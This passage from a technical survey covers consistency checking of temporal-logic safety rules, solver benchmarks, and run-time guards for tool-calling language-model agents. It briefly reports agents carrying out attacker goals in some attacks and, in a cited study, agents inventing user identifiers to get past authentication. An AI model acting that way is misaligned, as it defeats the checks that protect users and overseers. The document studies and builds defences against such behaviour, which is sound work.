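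A language model helped to write the formal proof, but this matters little because Lean applies the same checks to every proof. People still have to read the definitions and theorem statements, since Lean would also accept a correct proof about a slightly different rule. A proof about a rule also doesn't guarantee that a program implements it correctly. STLSAT is written in Rust, simplifies formulas before the search begins, and uses Z3 or its own routine to find contradictory conditions. A mistake in any of these parts could still produce a wrong verdict.

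### How to check a checker's verdict

Evaluating the original rules on the witness exposes a false "consistent". For the backup rules, the witness looks like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| backup | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | any | yes |

The trace breaks the first rule because there is no backup at step 3 or two steps later. A program for this test only has to apply the operators' definitions to a given trace. It needs no search and can be entirely separate from the checker.

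The test requires a value for every step up to the horizon, including those the checker skipped. Melani and colleagues fill in the missing values by copying, whereas STLSAT takes its witnesses from the basic tableau, which has no gaps. A failed test shows that the witness is wrong, but the rules may still be consistent, because another trace might satisfy them. The developer then has to run a different method.

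A "contradictory" verdict comes without a trace to evaluate, so the developer in the migration example would have no direct sign of the error and might weaken rules that were fine. The best protection is a second engine that works differently, such as the quantifier-free encoding, which writes out every step and so cannot skip steps incorrectly.

STLSAT contains three engines, but in parallel mode it returns the result of whichever finishes first, so a developer who wants to compare results has to let another engine finish as well. A separate tool is a stronger check, because all three engines work on the same internal representation of the formula, and a mistake made while reading the input could affect all of them.

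If the second engine is too slow for the full set of rules, giving it only the unsatisfiable core may be enough. A core of two or three rules may be short enough to check by hand, as with the irrigation rules. Some solvers can also produce a proof of unsatisfiability that a small independent program can verify. The proof covers only the constraints the solver received, so the translation from the temporal rules still needs checking.

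False "contradictory" verdicts are especially dangerous in redundancy checks, where a contradiction counts as proof that a rule is redundant. They may lead the developer to delete a safety rule that the agent needs, while the opposite error only leaves an unnecessary rule in place. It therefore makes sense to confirm every redundancy with a second engine before removing the rule.

The faulty rule doesn't seem to have affected the main published results. Zamponi and colleagues ran the old and new tools on ten named sets of requirements, including the railway, satellite and irrigation rules. On each set, all the tools that finished in time gave the same verdict. Six sets were consistent and four were contradictory. For each set, at least one of the encodings, which do not use jumps, gave the same verdict as the old tableau.

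But the agreement also means that these ten sets could not have revealed the error. Small formulas are better for finding such errors, because a program can try every possible trace and compare the result with the checker's answer. The backup formula has a horizon of 7 and needs only one true-or-false variable, so there are 2^8 = 256 traces to try.

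## How fast the methods are on published specifications

Three groups have published timings for largely the same formulas. Li and colleagues built the first collection and gave each check up to an hour. Melani and colleagues added engineering requirements in 2025 and lowered the limit to 120 seconds. Zamponi and colleagues kept that limit in 2026, when they compared STLSAT's three engines (the repaired tableau, the first-order encoding and the quantifier-free encoding) with the older tools.

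### The test formulas

The NASA-Boeing set is the nearest thing to a large collection of real requirements. Li and colleagues took 63 LTL requirements from models of projects at NASA and Boeing. They kept the real logical structure but invented the timing by adding a random interval to each temporal operator, in three versions with maximum limits of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. The formulas use only the temporal operators "always" and "eventually", and most don't nest them.

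The other large sets consist of randomly generated formulas. Two contain 4,000 MLTL formulas each, and in one of them every interval starts at 0. Li and colleagues reported 10,000 and 500 formulas of these types in their own article, but both later papers use 4,000 of each. Zamponi and colleagues generated two similar sets of 2,000 STL formulas. Each formula joins five or ten random parts with ∧, using a pool of ten numerical conditions over five variables. Nobody knew in advance which formulas were satisfiable.

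| Set | Formulas | Median horizon | Median nesting of temporal operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-Boeing | 63 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Random MLTL | 4,000 | 461 | 6 |
| Random MLTL, intervals from 0 | 4,000 | 316 | 6 |
| Random STL | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Random STL, intervals from 0 | 2,000 | about 206 | 5 |

There are also ten small engineering sets. Five have four requirements each, for a car, a thermostat, a water tank, a railroad and a battery. The others cover a powertrain, an automatic transmission with its fuel control, a satellite's pointing system, an aircraft function and the irrigation controller from earlier sections. The aircraft set, called the aerospace set, contains 31 requirements that an industrial partner supplied from a real system.

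Under one aerospace requirement, an inactive function must become active within one to three steps after a request if several conditions hold. One condition is that the airspeed stays above a minimum from the present step through the next five. The function must therefore activate or stay inactive before that condition can be fully checked. A consistency check does not detect this dependence on future values.

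### Results on the large sets

STLSAT's first-order encoding solved 62 of the 63 NASA-Boeing formulas, all within 80 seconds, and could not read the other. The original first-order encoding by Li and colleagues solved 46, ran out of time on 14 and could not read three. By Zamponi and colleagues' own counts, their first-order engine was fastest on 35 formulas and the tableau on 27, a narrower lead than they suggest when they write that their engine finished first on the large majority of this set.

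On random formulas the tableau won easily. The table counts how often each STLSAT engine was the fastest, leaving out ties.

| Set | Solved by at least one engine | Tableau fastest | First-order fastest | Quantifier-free fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-Boeing | 62 of 63 | 27 | 35 | 0 |
| Random MLTL | 3,602 of 4,000 | 3,319 | 249 | 17 |
| Random MLTL, intervals from 0 | 3,748 of 4,000 | 3,495 | 231 | 3 |
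| Random STL | 1,429 of 2,000 | 929 | 264 | 168 |
| Random STL, intervals from 0 | 1,272 of 2,000 | 966 | 144 | 121 |

For 10 per cent of the MLTL formulas, none of the three engines gave an answer. The share was 6 per cent when all intervals start at 0. For STL it was 29 per cent, and 36 per cent when all intervals start at 0. The increase for STL is surprising, because intervals that start at 0 make MLTL easier in theory and the STL formulas with such intervals have shorter horizons. It is probably because these formulas are more deeply nested. The most deeply nested 5 per cent have about 12 or more levels of temporal operators, compared with 8 in the other STL set.

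STLTree, the older tableau tool, is the Python program by Melani and colleagues that contains the faulty jump rule. STLSAT's tableau was faster than STLTree on random MLTL formulas, even though the repaired rule allows fewer jumps. Zamponi and colleagues attribute this to STLSAT's more efficient implementation. STLTree did slightly better on random STL formulas, but that lead is somewhat doubtful because the comparison counts any answer returned in time, even a wrong one.

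### Results on the engineering sets

The next table gives the times in seconds from the 2026 tests. A dash means that the program had no answer after 120 seconds.

| Set | Rules | Horizon | Verdict | STLTree (old tableau) | STLSAT tableau | STLSAT first-order | STLSAT quantifier-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 100 | consistent | 0.53 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Thermostat | 4 | 40 | consistent | 0.49 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.019 |
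| Water tank | 4 | 50 | consistent | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| Railroad | 4 | 100 | contradictory | 5.4 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| Battery | 4 | 64 | consistent | 0.59 | 0.009 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Powertrain | 9 | 1,250 | consistent | 2.3 | 25 | 0.019 | 1.1 |
| Transmission and fuel | 10 | 2,020 | contradictory | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.018 | 0.19 |
| Satellite | 37 | 13,799 | contradictory | 3.1 | – | 0.020 | – |
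| Aerospace | 31 | 1,010 | consistent | 8.8 | – | – | 38 |
| Irrigation | 3 | 160 | contradictory | 0.68 | 0.040 | – | 0.031 |

STLTree is the only program that gave an answer on all ten sets. The repaired tableau timed out on the satellite and aerospace sets, which STLTree finished in 3 and 9 seconds. STLTree's answers on these two sets were correct, but a developer with only the two tableaux would have had to choose between an answer from STLTree, which is unsound, and no answer.

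On the powertrain set, the repaired tableau took 25 seconds, more than ten times as long as STLTree. With jumps switched off it took 22 seconds, so the repaired rule saved no time there. The rule roughly halved the time on the car, railroad and battery sets, although these took only milliseconds. Across all the test formulas, Zamponi and colleagues found that the repaired rule usually helped, and that checking whether a jump is allowed added almost no time when it didn't.

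Small differences in the table mean little. STLTree takes half a second on the easiest sets, but that is mostly the time Python needs to start, which Melani and colleagues put at 0.3 seconds or more on their machine. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable because both the machines and the programs differed. STLTree took 0.24 seconds on the railroad set in the 2025 tests and 5.4 seconds in the 2026 tests. The quantifier-free encoding took 19 seconds on the powertrain set in an implementation by Melani and colleagues and about one second in STLSAT, but it was slower in STLSAT on the aerospace set.

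### What makes a specification hard

Melani and colleagues tested which features matter by switching off STLTree's optimisations one at a time. Besides jumping, the program has these:

- **Special rules for G and F.** Without them, the program treats both as cases of "until" and "release", and every "always" then splits the tree in two.
- **Rewriting.** The program merges overlapping intervals and simplifies nested ones before and during the search.
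- **Early conflict check.** It looks for contradictory conditions before each expansion instead of only at the end of a time step.
- **Memory.** It stores rejected nodes and rejects any later node that demands at least as much.
- **Easy operators first.** After each move in time, it checks the temporal operators that contain no others before it considers the full label.

The times are again in seconds, and a dash means more than 120. All columns except "no jumps" use the faulty jump rule.

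| Set | Everything on | No jumps | No G and F rules | No rewriting | No early check | No memory | No easy operators first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad | 0.24 | 0.75 | – | – | 0.26 | – | 0.38 |
| Powertrain | 1.2 | 93 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.53 |
| Transmission and fuel | 0.70 | 0.75 | – | 0.85 | 1.2 | 14 | – |
| Satellite | 1.9 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Aerospace | 4.9 | – | 16 | – | – | 4.9 | 3.2 |

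The satellite set needed all six optimisations. The description of STLSAT's repaired tableau, which failed on this set, includes simplification but neither a memory of rejected nodes nor the easy-operators-first check. The stricter jump rule is therefore unlikely to fully explain the failure, and adding the missing optimisations might recover some of the lost speed without sacrificing soundness.

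Long intervals favour a tableau that can jump ahead in time, but they slow the quantifier-free encoding. In the 2025 tests, STLTree was faster than such an encoding on eight of nine benchmark sets. On the powertrain rules, STLTree took 1.2 seconds and the encoding took 19. The encoding timed out on the satellite rules. Long intervals alone hardly affect the first-order encoding, as its results on the NASA-Boeing formulas show.

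**An "eventually" inside an "always"** is the tableau's worst case. Melani and colleagues give the example

G[0,10] F[30,40](x > 0) ∧ G[30,50](x ≤ 0).

The outer "always" creates a new obligation at each step from 0 to 10, and even the old rule allows no jump until step 40, when the tree is already very large. The first obligation, F[30,40](x > 0), contradicts the second half of the formula. The easy-operators-first check finds this contradiction immediately because it sets the nested operator aside and checks the rest of the formula.

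The railroad rules don't allow this shortcut. One has an "eventually" inside an "always", and the other has an "if … then" inside an "always", which adds a choice at every step. STLTree could solve the set only because many of the resulting subtrees are near-copies, which it can reject from memory. This was the only set on which the quantifier-free encoding beat STLTree in 2025.

The SMT solver has an advantage on formulas with **a large propositional part**, meaning many "and"s, "or"s and "if"s relative to the temporal operators. Melani and colleagues suggest this is why the first-order encoding did well on the NASA-Boeing formulas. Researchers have spent decades improving SMT solvers on formulas of this kind.

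The satellite and aerospace rules have a similar problem. They use variables with a few possible values, written as x = 0 ∨ x = 1 ∨ x = 2, along with separate rules for each value. Without an early conflict check, the search keeps expanding nodes that already contain both x = 0 and x = 2, and STLTree ran out of time on both sets when it ran without the check. Rules about which tool an agent is calling would probably look similar, since a tool call is also a choice from a short list.

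**Whether the rules are consistent** also affects speed, because a tableau can stop early only if they are. In Zamponi and colleagues' results, the tableau was fastest on 69 per cent of the satisfiable random STL formulas and 55 per cent of the unsatisfiable ones. The first-order encoding was fastest on 14 per cent of the satisfiable formulas and 29 per cent of the unsatisfiable ones, or 4 and 24 per cent when the intervals started at 0. The encoding may do better on unsatisfiable formulas because an SMT solver can sometimes prove a contradiction from a few time steps and ignore the rest of the formula.

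Li and colleagues found that nearly all their original formulas were satisfiable, so they built 800 unsatisfiable ones by joining common patterns such as "every *a* must be followed by *b*". The first-order encoding again did best, except with short time limits. This suggests that, in everyday use, a tableau suits sets that are probably consistent, while the first-order encoding is a good second check when a developer suspects a conflict.

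An optimisation can also speed up checks of contradictory specifications but slow down checks of consistent ones. Checking easy operators first greatly helped STLTree on the transmission and satellite rules, which are contradictory, but more than doubled its time on the consistent powertrain rules. It also made STLTree much slower on random MLTL formulas.

### Running several engines at once

A developer can't reliably pick the fastest engine from a specification's intervals and nesting alone, because speed also depends on the verdict, which is unknown before the check runs. STLSAT's parallel mode removes the need to choose, but it uses up to three times the computing power.

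Using STLSAT's engines together helps most on the engineering sets. No single engine solved all ten sets. The tableau and the first-order encoding each solved eight, and the quantifier-free encoding solved nine. Together they solved all ten, including every set that STLTree solves. The fastest engine on each set took less than 0.04 seconds for nine of the sets and 38 seconds for the aerospace set. On the random formulas, Zamponi and colleagues report only a slight benefit, since the tableau usually finishes first.

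A model checker could be a useful fourth engine for rules with short time limits, but it would need to run alongside other engines. When Li and colleagues raised the maximum time limit in their random formulas to 600, the model checker crashed on more than half of them. The translations to LTL were not competitive at any interval length.

### Newer solvers

The 2026 comparison omits at least one recent method, a new encoding for MLTL proposed in *Scalable MLTL Runtime Monitoring and Satisfiability via Bit-Vector Encoding* (Johannsen, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The encoding uses bit vectors, which are rows of bits that a solver handles as single values. It is an obvious candidate for the next comparison, though only for rules without numerical conditions.

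Other recent tools handle metric temporal logics that give events exact times instead of step numbers and include operators about the past, such as "since". *TEMPORA* (2025) reports checking one formula in less than two milliseconds, but its timings exclude the initial translation into automata. Solving time can also depend heavily on the program that does the final search. *MightyPPL* (2025) reports that its tool solved one test formula in 0.06 seconds with one such program and had no answer after 300 seconds with another. *MightyPPL* (2026) adds a comparison with TEMPORA, in which infinite traces were harder than finite ones for both tools. None of these times can be compared with STLSAT's, because the logics and test formulas are different.

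### How far the timings apply to agents

None of these test sets was written for a language-model agent. The engineering sets are probably the best guide, since their rules are meant to constrain a system. None of them nests more than three temporal operators, and six of the ten use only "always" and "eventually". The refund agent's rules have the same form and are smaller than any of the ten sets. They have two propositions and a horizon of about 24 steps, so a check should take milliseconds.

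The methods' speed on rules with longer time windows is harder to judge. A six-hour limit in one-second steps exceeds the satellite set's horizon, and a rule such as "at most twice in any six hours" also needs nested operators. The random STL formulas combine long horizons with nesting, and more than a quarter of them went unsolved. But a third of their temporal operators are "until" or "release", and they are typically nested more deeply than the formulas in any of the engineering sets, so the methods would probably fail less often on rules written by people.

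## Checking rules for agents that call software tools

To check rules for a software agent, a developer has to decide what counts as a variable and what counts as a step. The developer also has to write down some facts about the tools, because leaving one out can make contradictory rules look consistent.

### From tool calls to a trace

The simplest encoding gives each tool one proposition, which is true at the steps where the agent calls that tool. This is enough to express rules about order, such as "log the customer in before paying a refund".

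Many rules also depend on a call's arguments. For a rule about where refunds may go, the developer could use separate propositions for "refund to card" and "refund to gift card". But ten tools that each take an order number, in a shop with a thousand orders, would need ten thousand propositions. In that case, it is better to treat arguments as data, with variables at each step for the tool and its arguments. A rule such as "refund the same order that the customer asked about" compares values from two steps. STL's basic conditions can't express such a comparison because each concerns a single step, but a developer who writes constraints for an SMT solver directly can state order₃ = order₅.

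A step can represent one call or a fixed amount of clock time. If each call is a step, F[1,3] email means that one of the next three calls sends an email, however long that takes. If each second is a step, the same formula requires an email within three seconds, but most steps contain no call. A compromise is to use one step per call and record the clock time of each call as a number. A limit of ten minutes then becomes a constraint on the difference between two recorded times, which again requires comparing values across steps.

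### Two rules that conflict because of a fact

Suppose an agent has five tools: *login*, *score* (which computes a fraud score), *balance* (which checks the shop's account), *refund* and *email*. Each call is one step, and there are four rules:

- **Login rule:** ¬refund U[0,21] login. The customer logs in by step 21, and the agent pays no refund before that.
- **Score rule:** G[0,20](F[1,1] refund → score). The agent computes a fraud score in the step just before any refund, so that the score is fresh.
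- **Balance rule:** G[0,20](F[1,1] refund → balance). The agent checks the account in the step just before any refund.
- **Email rule:** G[0,21](refund → F[1,3] email). An email follows every refund within three steps.

To avoid a vacuous answer, the developer adds F[1,21] refund. The solver reports that the rules are consistent and might return this witness:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
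| calls | login | score and balance | refund | email |

The agent can't produce this trace, because it makes two calls at step 1. But the solver treats the five propositions as unrelated, and no rule prevents two of them from being true together. The missing fact is

G[0,24] ¬(score ∧ balance),

along with the same statement for the other nine pairs of tools. With these facts added, the rules are contradictory. The score rule and the balance rule both claim the step before the refund, and only one call fits there. The login and email rules play no part in the conflict.

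One repair is to let the fraud score be up to two steps old:

G[0,19](F[2,2] refund → (score ∨ F[1,1] score)).

The agent can then call *login*, *score*, *balance*, *refund* and *email* in that order.

If each step has only one call, the MLTL and STL versions of the login rule also agree. The two logics define "until" differently, so the MLTL version allows a refund in the same step as the login and the STL version doesn't, but a step with only one call can't contain both.

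A developer can encode the assumption that an agent never calls two tools in the same step by using a single variable for the tool, with a different number for each tool. But the assumption has to be true of the actual system. Some agents make several calls in parallel, and a step of one second can contain two calls. A false assumption can make the checker report a contradiction that doesn't exist, and leaving out a true one can hide a real contradiction.

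Other facts concern what the tools do. Suppose the policy requires the agent to cancel an order before refunding it. The cancellation tool accepts only undelivered orders, and the refund tool accepts only delivered ones. If a cancelled order never gets delivered, the agent can never pay a refund. The policy doesn't mention delivery, so a check of the rules alone would miss this conflict. The check must include the conditions under which each tool works. It must also include what stays the same, because otherwise the solver could let a cancelled order become delivered for no reason.

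### Agent-C: a solver query before every call

Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, uses Z3 while the agent is running. Its trace has one event per position. An event contains the tool, its arguments, its output and any relevant database values from just before the call. Developers write rules in five forms, which they can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

| Form | Meaning |
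|---|---|
| Forall | every call to tool P meets a condition |
| Exists | at least one call to P meets a condition |
| Before | every call to P has an earlier call to Q |
| After | every call to P has a later call to Q |
| Seq | at least one call to P has a later call to Q |

The last three forms can also include conditions on the two calls. For example, one retail rule requires the agent to have looked up a user by email before it opens an order, and that user must own the order. The forms have no time limits and cannot express "immediately before", so they can express "login before refund" but not the score rule above.

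Before and Seq are easy to confuse. For logins and refunds, Before requires every refund to have an earlier login, while Seq requires a login and later a refund. A session without refunds therefore satisfies Before but not Seq. The session *refund*, *login*, *refund* satisfies Seq but violates Before, because its first refund has no earlier login.

When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C reads the database values that the rules mention and adds the call to the trace so far. Z3 then searches for a finite continuation that satisfies all the rules. If Z3 finds one, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the point where the rejected call began, while models behind a commercial API need a new prompt. A solver timeout also blocks the call.

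Agent-C can avoid some dead ends because Z3 checks possible continuations. For example, without their time limits, the two earlier promise rules require a refund after every promise and forbid any refund after a promise. Agent-C rejects the promise itself because no continuation is acceptable. However, this is not a realizability check, because the solver also chooses the results of future calls. It may assume a successful login that the customer never completes.

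The evaluation used τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The table gives percentages without and with Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules.

| Domain and model | Rules obeyed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
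| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |

The perfect scores for obeying the rules are close to guaranteed, since Agent-C blocks any action that breaks them. The attack results are more informative because the researchers listed the harmful actions by hand. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attacker's goal in 5 of 17 retail attacks. With Agent-C, no model did so in either domain, though 17 attacks per domain is a small test.

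The gain in completed tasks was much larger for the weaker model. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based guard, completed 38.7 per cent of the airline tasks, slightly more than Agent-C, but 37.4 per cent of the retail tasks, far fewer than Agent-C. Enforcement also increased Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task across both domains, from 333 seconds without Agent-C to 480 with it.

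Agent-C's published procedure doesn't separately check the rules for conflicts. The solver first runs when the model proposes a call or tries to finish. If the rules contradict each other, it would reject every call, and the developer would see an agent that only records errors. The paper proves that if the empty trace fails the solver's test, so does every other trace, so one query before the agent starts would fully check the rules for consistency. Rules that make a single tool unusable would still pass, but the developer could find them by running one more query per tool with an Exists rule for that tool added.

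Such queries would be especially useful for rules that a language model has written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a set for the retail tasks, and Qwen3-8B scored the same with it as with the handwritten set. But one of the published examples is much weaker than it looks. It joins six Before rules with "or", where "and" was presumably intended. Each rule requires a customer lookup before a different tool that changes orders. A Before rule holds if the agent never calls its tool, so the whole group holds in any session where the agent leaves at least one of the six tools unused.

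### MANTRA: comparing rules with a model of the tools

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) checks rules before anyone uses them, although its rules are for grading agents, not restraining them. A language model is given a procedural manual and a list of tools, and writes a task and a set of checks that the agent's trace must pass. Separately, it writes a world model, which lists when the agent may call each tool and what each call changes. Z3 then searches for a trace on which the checks and the world model disagree.

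The encoding covers traces of up to h calls:

- An integer tᵢ gives the tool at step i, and further variables give its arguments. One value of tᵢ means "no call". Once it appears, all later steps must have it too, which allows for shorter traces.
- Every state variable, such as *in stock*, has h+1 copies, one for the start and one for the situation after each step.
- If tᵢ is a particular tool, that tool's conditions must hold before step i and its effects must hold afterwards.
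- State variables that a tool's effects do not mention keep their values.

The encoding contains both kinds of fact from the shop example. The single integer allows only one call per step, and the last constraint prevents the state from changing for no reason.

The checks can require a call, forbid one, or require two calls to happen in a given order. Two of the ordering checks, *before* and *after*, hold vacuously if the call in question never happens. The other two, *precedes* and *follows*, require both calls to happen.

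In one example, an employee needs a monitor that the company has in stock. The checks required the agent to look up the inventory and to assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, but did not say in which order. Under the world model, the agent may assign a worker only after checking the inventory. Z3 returned a trace with the two calls in the wrong order, which passed the checks and broke the world model. The repair was a new check that the inventory lookup *precedes* the assignment. In the encoding, this becomes

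tᵢ = check inventory ∧ tⱼ = assign worker, for some steps i < j.

With h = 16, that is a list of 120 alternatives joined by "or".

The new check rules out Z3's trace, but it has the same weakness as Agent-C's Seq. The trace *assign*, *check*, *assign* still passes, even though the first assignment comes before *check*. Unless another check forbids a second assignment, an *after* check would be the better fix, because it requires an inventory lookup before every assignment.

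This example comes from the forward search, which looks for traces that pass all the checks but break a condition in the world model. Such a trace suggests that the checks are too loose or the world model is too strict. For each check, the backward search looks for a trace that obeys the world model and passes all the other checks but fails that one. This is the earlier redundancy query, but here it flags a check exactly when the check is *not* redundant. A flagged check may be too strict, or it may require the agent to do the task, which the world model doesn't because it only describes permitted actions. A language model decides whether to remove the check.

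Neither search tests whether the checks can all hold together. If they contradict each other, no trace satisfies them all, so the forward search finds nothing. The backward search will usually expose a single contradiction, because leaving out one of the conflicting checks makes the rest satisfiable. But if the checks both require and forbid a refund, and also both require and forbid an email, leaving out any one check still leaves a contradiction, so neither search finds a trace and the set passes. A standard consistency query on the checks and the world model together would detect these contradictions.

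Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases in six domains, including airline rules, cabin safety and office purchasing. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for all the writing and judging and allowed up to five rounds of repairs. The forward search passed 373 cases, and 297 remained after the backward search. The researchers inspected these and kept 285. The inspection was important because the same language model wrote the checks and the world model, and the solver cannot detect a mistake that appears in both. The researchers found no such mistakes.

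Six smaller language models then attempted each task five times. Of the 10,895 checks they failed, 58 per cent failed because the agent never made a required call, and 18 per cent because it made only one of the two calls in an ordering check. Another 20 per cent failed because the agent made a forbidden call. Only 2 per cent failed because it made the right calls in the wrong order. The skipped calls were mostly lookups, so a rule set that only forbids actions would miss many of these failures.

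With a limit of 16 calls, the search misses any disagreement that takes more calls to appear. Suppose the manual allows at most 20 refunds per session, and the world model includes this limit but the checks don't. The shortest trace that shows the difference has 21 refunds, so the search finds no conflict. Anand and colleagues chose 16 because most of their tasks need only a few calls, and because longer traces make Z3 take much longer to prove that there is no conflict.

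In a consistency check, a length limit can cause the opposite error, a false contradiction. If the shortest permitted session has 17 calls, a solver restricted to 16 finds no permitted session and reports that the rules conflict. For bounded temporal formulas, the horizon gives a length sufficient to avoid this error. MANTRA's ordering checks have no time limits and therefore no horizon, so the developer must use judgement to choose a length.

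### Which systems check their rules before use

Dantas and colleagues classify 38 studies by when checking happens: 15 before execution, 8 at run time, 6 afterwards and 9 with no defined moment. Checking before execution here means comparing a plan, workflow or program with the rules. The classification has no category for comparing the rules with each other.

AgentProof extracts a graph of an agent's workflow and checks it against temporal policies. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a policy about human approval. VeriGuard comes closer to checking the rules themselves. It generates a policy for the agent, verifies it against a formal contract before use, and enforces it at run time. But it doesn't test whether the contract's requirements are consistent with each other.

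Other systems resolve conflicts between rules only when an agent attempts an action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which uses policies written in Datalog, a database language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. For example, FORGE blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted input and secret data may have influenced it. Its input explicitly includes domain facts, such as user roles and file classifications. FORGE orders two events only if one could have influenced the other, so it doesn't need a single sequence of steps and suits several agents working at the same time.

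If one Datalog rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE denies the action. FORGE therefore always reaches a verdict, but the verdict doesn't show whether the rules contain a mistake. Suppose one department allows any refund that a customer has requested, and another denies any payment influenced by untrusted input. If customers' messages count as untrusted, the agent can never pay a requested refund, although each denial looks correct by itself. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy they receive expresses what its writer intended.

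*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses sequents, statements that certain facts logically imply a conclusion. The system translates policy text into rules about the present state, such as ¬(sensitive information ∧ publishing). At each message or action, a language model judges which facts are true, and a logical test finds the rules that those facts violate. A "referee", also a language model, then makes the final decision based on how serious the violation is and how risky the agent's recent behaviour has been, so a minor violation doesn't necessarily lead to a block.

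| System | Before use | While the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProof | checks a workflow against the rules | – |
| VeriGuard | checks a generated policy against a contract | enforces the policy |
| MANTRA | checks generated rules against a world model | records calls for grading |
| Agent-C | has no separate conflict check | blocks calls that have no permitted continuation |
| FORGE | assumes that the policy is faithful | blocks actions, with denials taking priority |
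| QuadSentinel | translates policy text into rules | leaves the final decision to a referee |

Rules that only forbid actions can never contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all. The usual consistency check is therefore of little use for systems that only block actions. A more useful query combines the rules and the facts about the tools with the requirement that the agent finish a typical task. If this combination is unsatisfiable, the rules leave no permitted way to finish the task.

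This query would also help explain poor results from enforcement. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which a guard blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often tried other unsafe routes, such as inventing user identifiers to get past authentication. The low completion rate could mean that the agents missed a permitted route or that the rules left none. A developer can use the query to test for the second possibility before running the agent.

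## Rules drafted from natural language

Most safety rules for agents start as sentences in a policy document, and developers often use a language model to translate them into formulas. The solver checks only the formulas, so a faulty translation can hide a conflict in the policy, introduce a new one, or produce rules that are consistent but don't match the policy.

### Four outcomes

This example assumes that the deadline rule, "refund every request within three steps", is translated correctly. The table pairs that rule with a second one. As before, the check requires at least one request (F[0,20] request) so that the solver can't return a vacuous witness.

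| Outcome | Second rule in English | Drafted formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict kept | "After a request, no refund for the next 4 steps" | G[0,20](request → G[0,4] ¬refund) | contradictory |
| Real conflict lost | "After a request, no refund for the next 4 steps" | G[0,20](request → F[0,4] ¬refund) | consistent |
| False conflict introduced | "Never pay a refund to a gift card" | G[0,23] ¬refund | contradictory |
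| Consistent, but with another meaning | "Log the customer in before any refund" | F[0,21] login | consistent |

In the second row, one wrong letter turns "no refund at any of these steps" into "no refund at one or more of these steps", a rule that is easy to obey. In the third, the draft omits the words "to a gift card". In the fourth, the draft requires a login at some point but allows the agent to pay the refund first.

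The check reports a conflict only when a real one survives translation or the translation creates a false one. The solver gives the same verdict in both cases, but the developer should change the policy in the first and the formula in the second. A real conflict that is lost in translation is worse, because the developer has run the check that should have found it and now has a reason to stop looking.

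### Logical form and grounding

A correct formula needs the right logical form, meaning the right operators in the right arrangement. It also needs grounding, which ties each symbol to the right variable, event or tool call. For example, "Eventually pick up the package from room A" has the form F p, where F means "eventually" and p stands for the action. Grounding replaces p with the system's name for that action, such as pick_up(package1, roomA).

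*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured both on instructions for traffic lights, search-and-rescue robots and a warehouse. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of formulas with the right form, and the second is the percentage that also had the right symbols.

| System | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2LTL (prompts GPT-4.1 with templates) | 43.6 / 38.4 | 41.8 / 35.4 | 42.6 / 26.2 |
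| NL2TL (replaces phrases with placeholders, then translates) | 98.7 / 60.1 | 95.0 / 54.4 | 99.0 / 46.2 |
| Lang2LTL (matches phrases to known names by similarity) | 100 / 73.6 | 100 / 59.0 | 100 / 38.8 |
| GinSign | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 93.4 | 100 / 95.0 |

NL2TL and Lang2LTL almost always produce formulas of the right form, but grounding errors lower their scores by 26 to 61 percentage points. GinSign avoids most of this loss by splitting grounding into two steps. A small language model first picks the action from a list of four to seven, then picks each argument from the names of the right type. In domains left out of its training, GinSign chose the right argument at least 94 per cent of the time, but its F1 score, which combines wrong and missed assignments, fell to between 61 and 73 per cent. It therefore probably did badly on the less common names.

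The instructions come from VLTL-Bench, a benchmark with 43 sentence patterns. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* and tested each step separately. Given sentences with the correct placeholders, NL2TL's translation model got every formula right. Grounding was much less accurate. The best results were 82 per cent of symbols correct for search and rescue, 70 per cent for traffic lights and 34 per cent for the warehouse, where *bench* appears in the instructions as "long chair" and *wine_glass* as "glass for alcoholic beverage". At most 69, 51 and 13 per cent of sentences, respectively, had every symbol right.

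The best complete system on VLTL-Bench, NL2TL, scored between 46 and 60 per cent. The GinSign table gives the same figures for NL2TL, so the two papers provide only one measurement. The figures may also be too high. They almost exactly match the results of a test that a wrong formula can pass, because the formula only had to be true of one sample trace and false of another. This would explain how NL2TL scored 46 per cent on the warehouse when at most 13 per cent of sentences had all their symbols right. However, the grounding tests used GPT-3.5 and two small GPT-4 models, which are far weaker than current ones.

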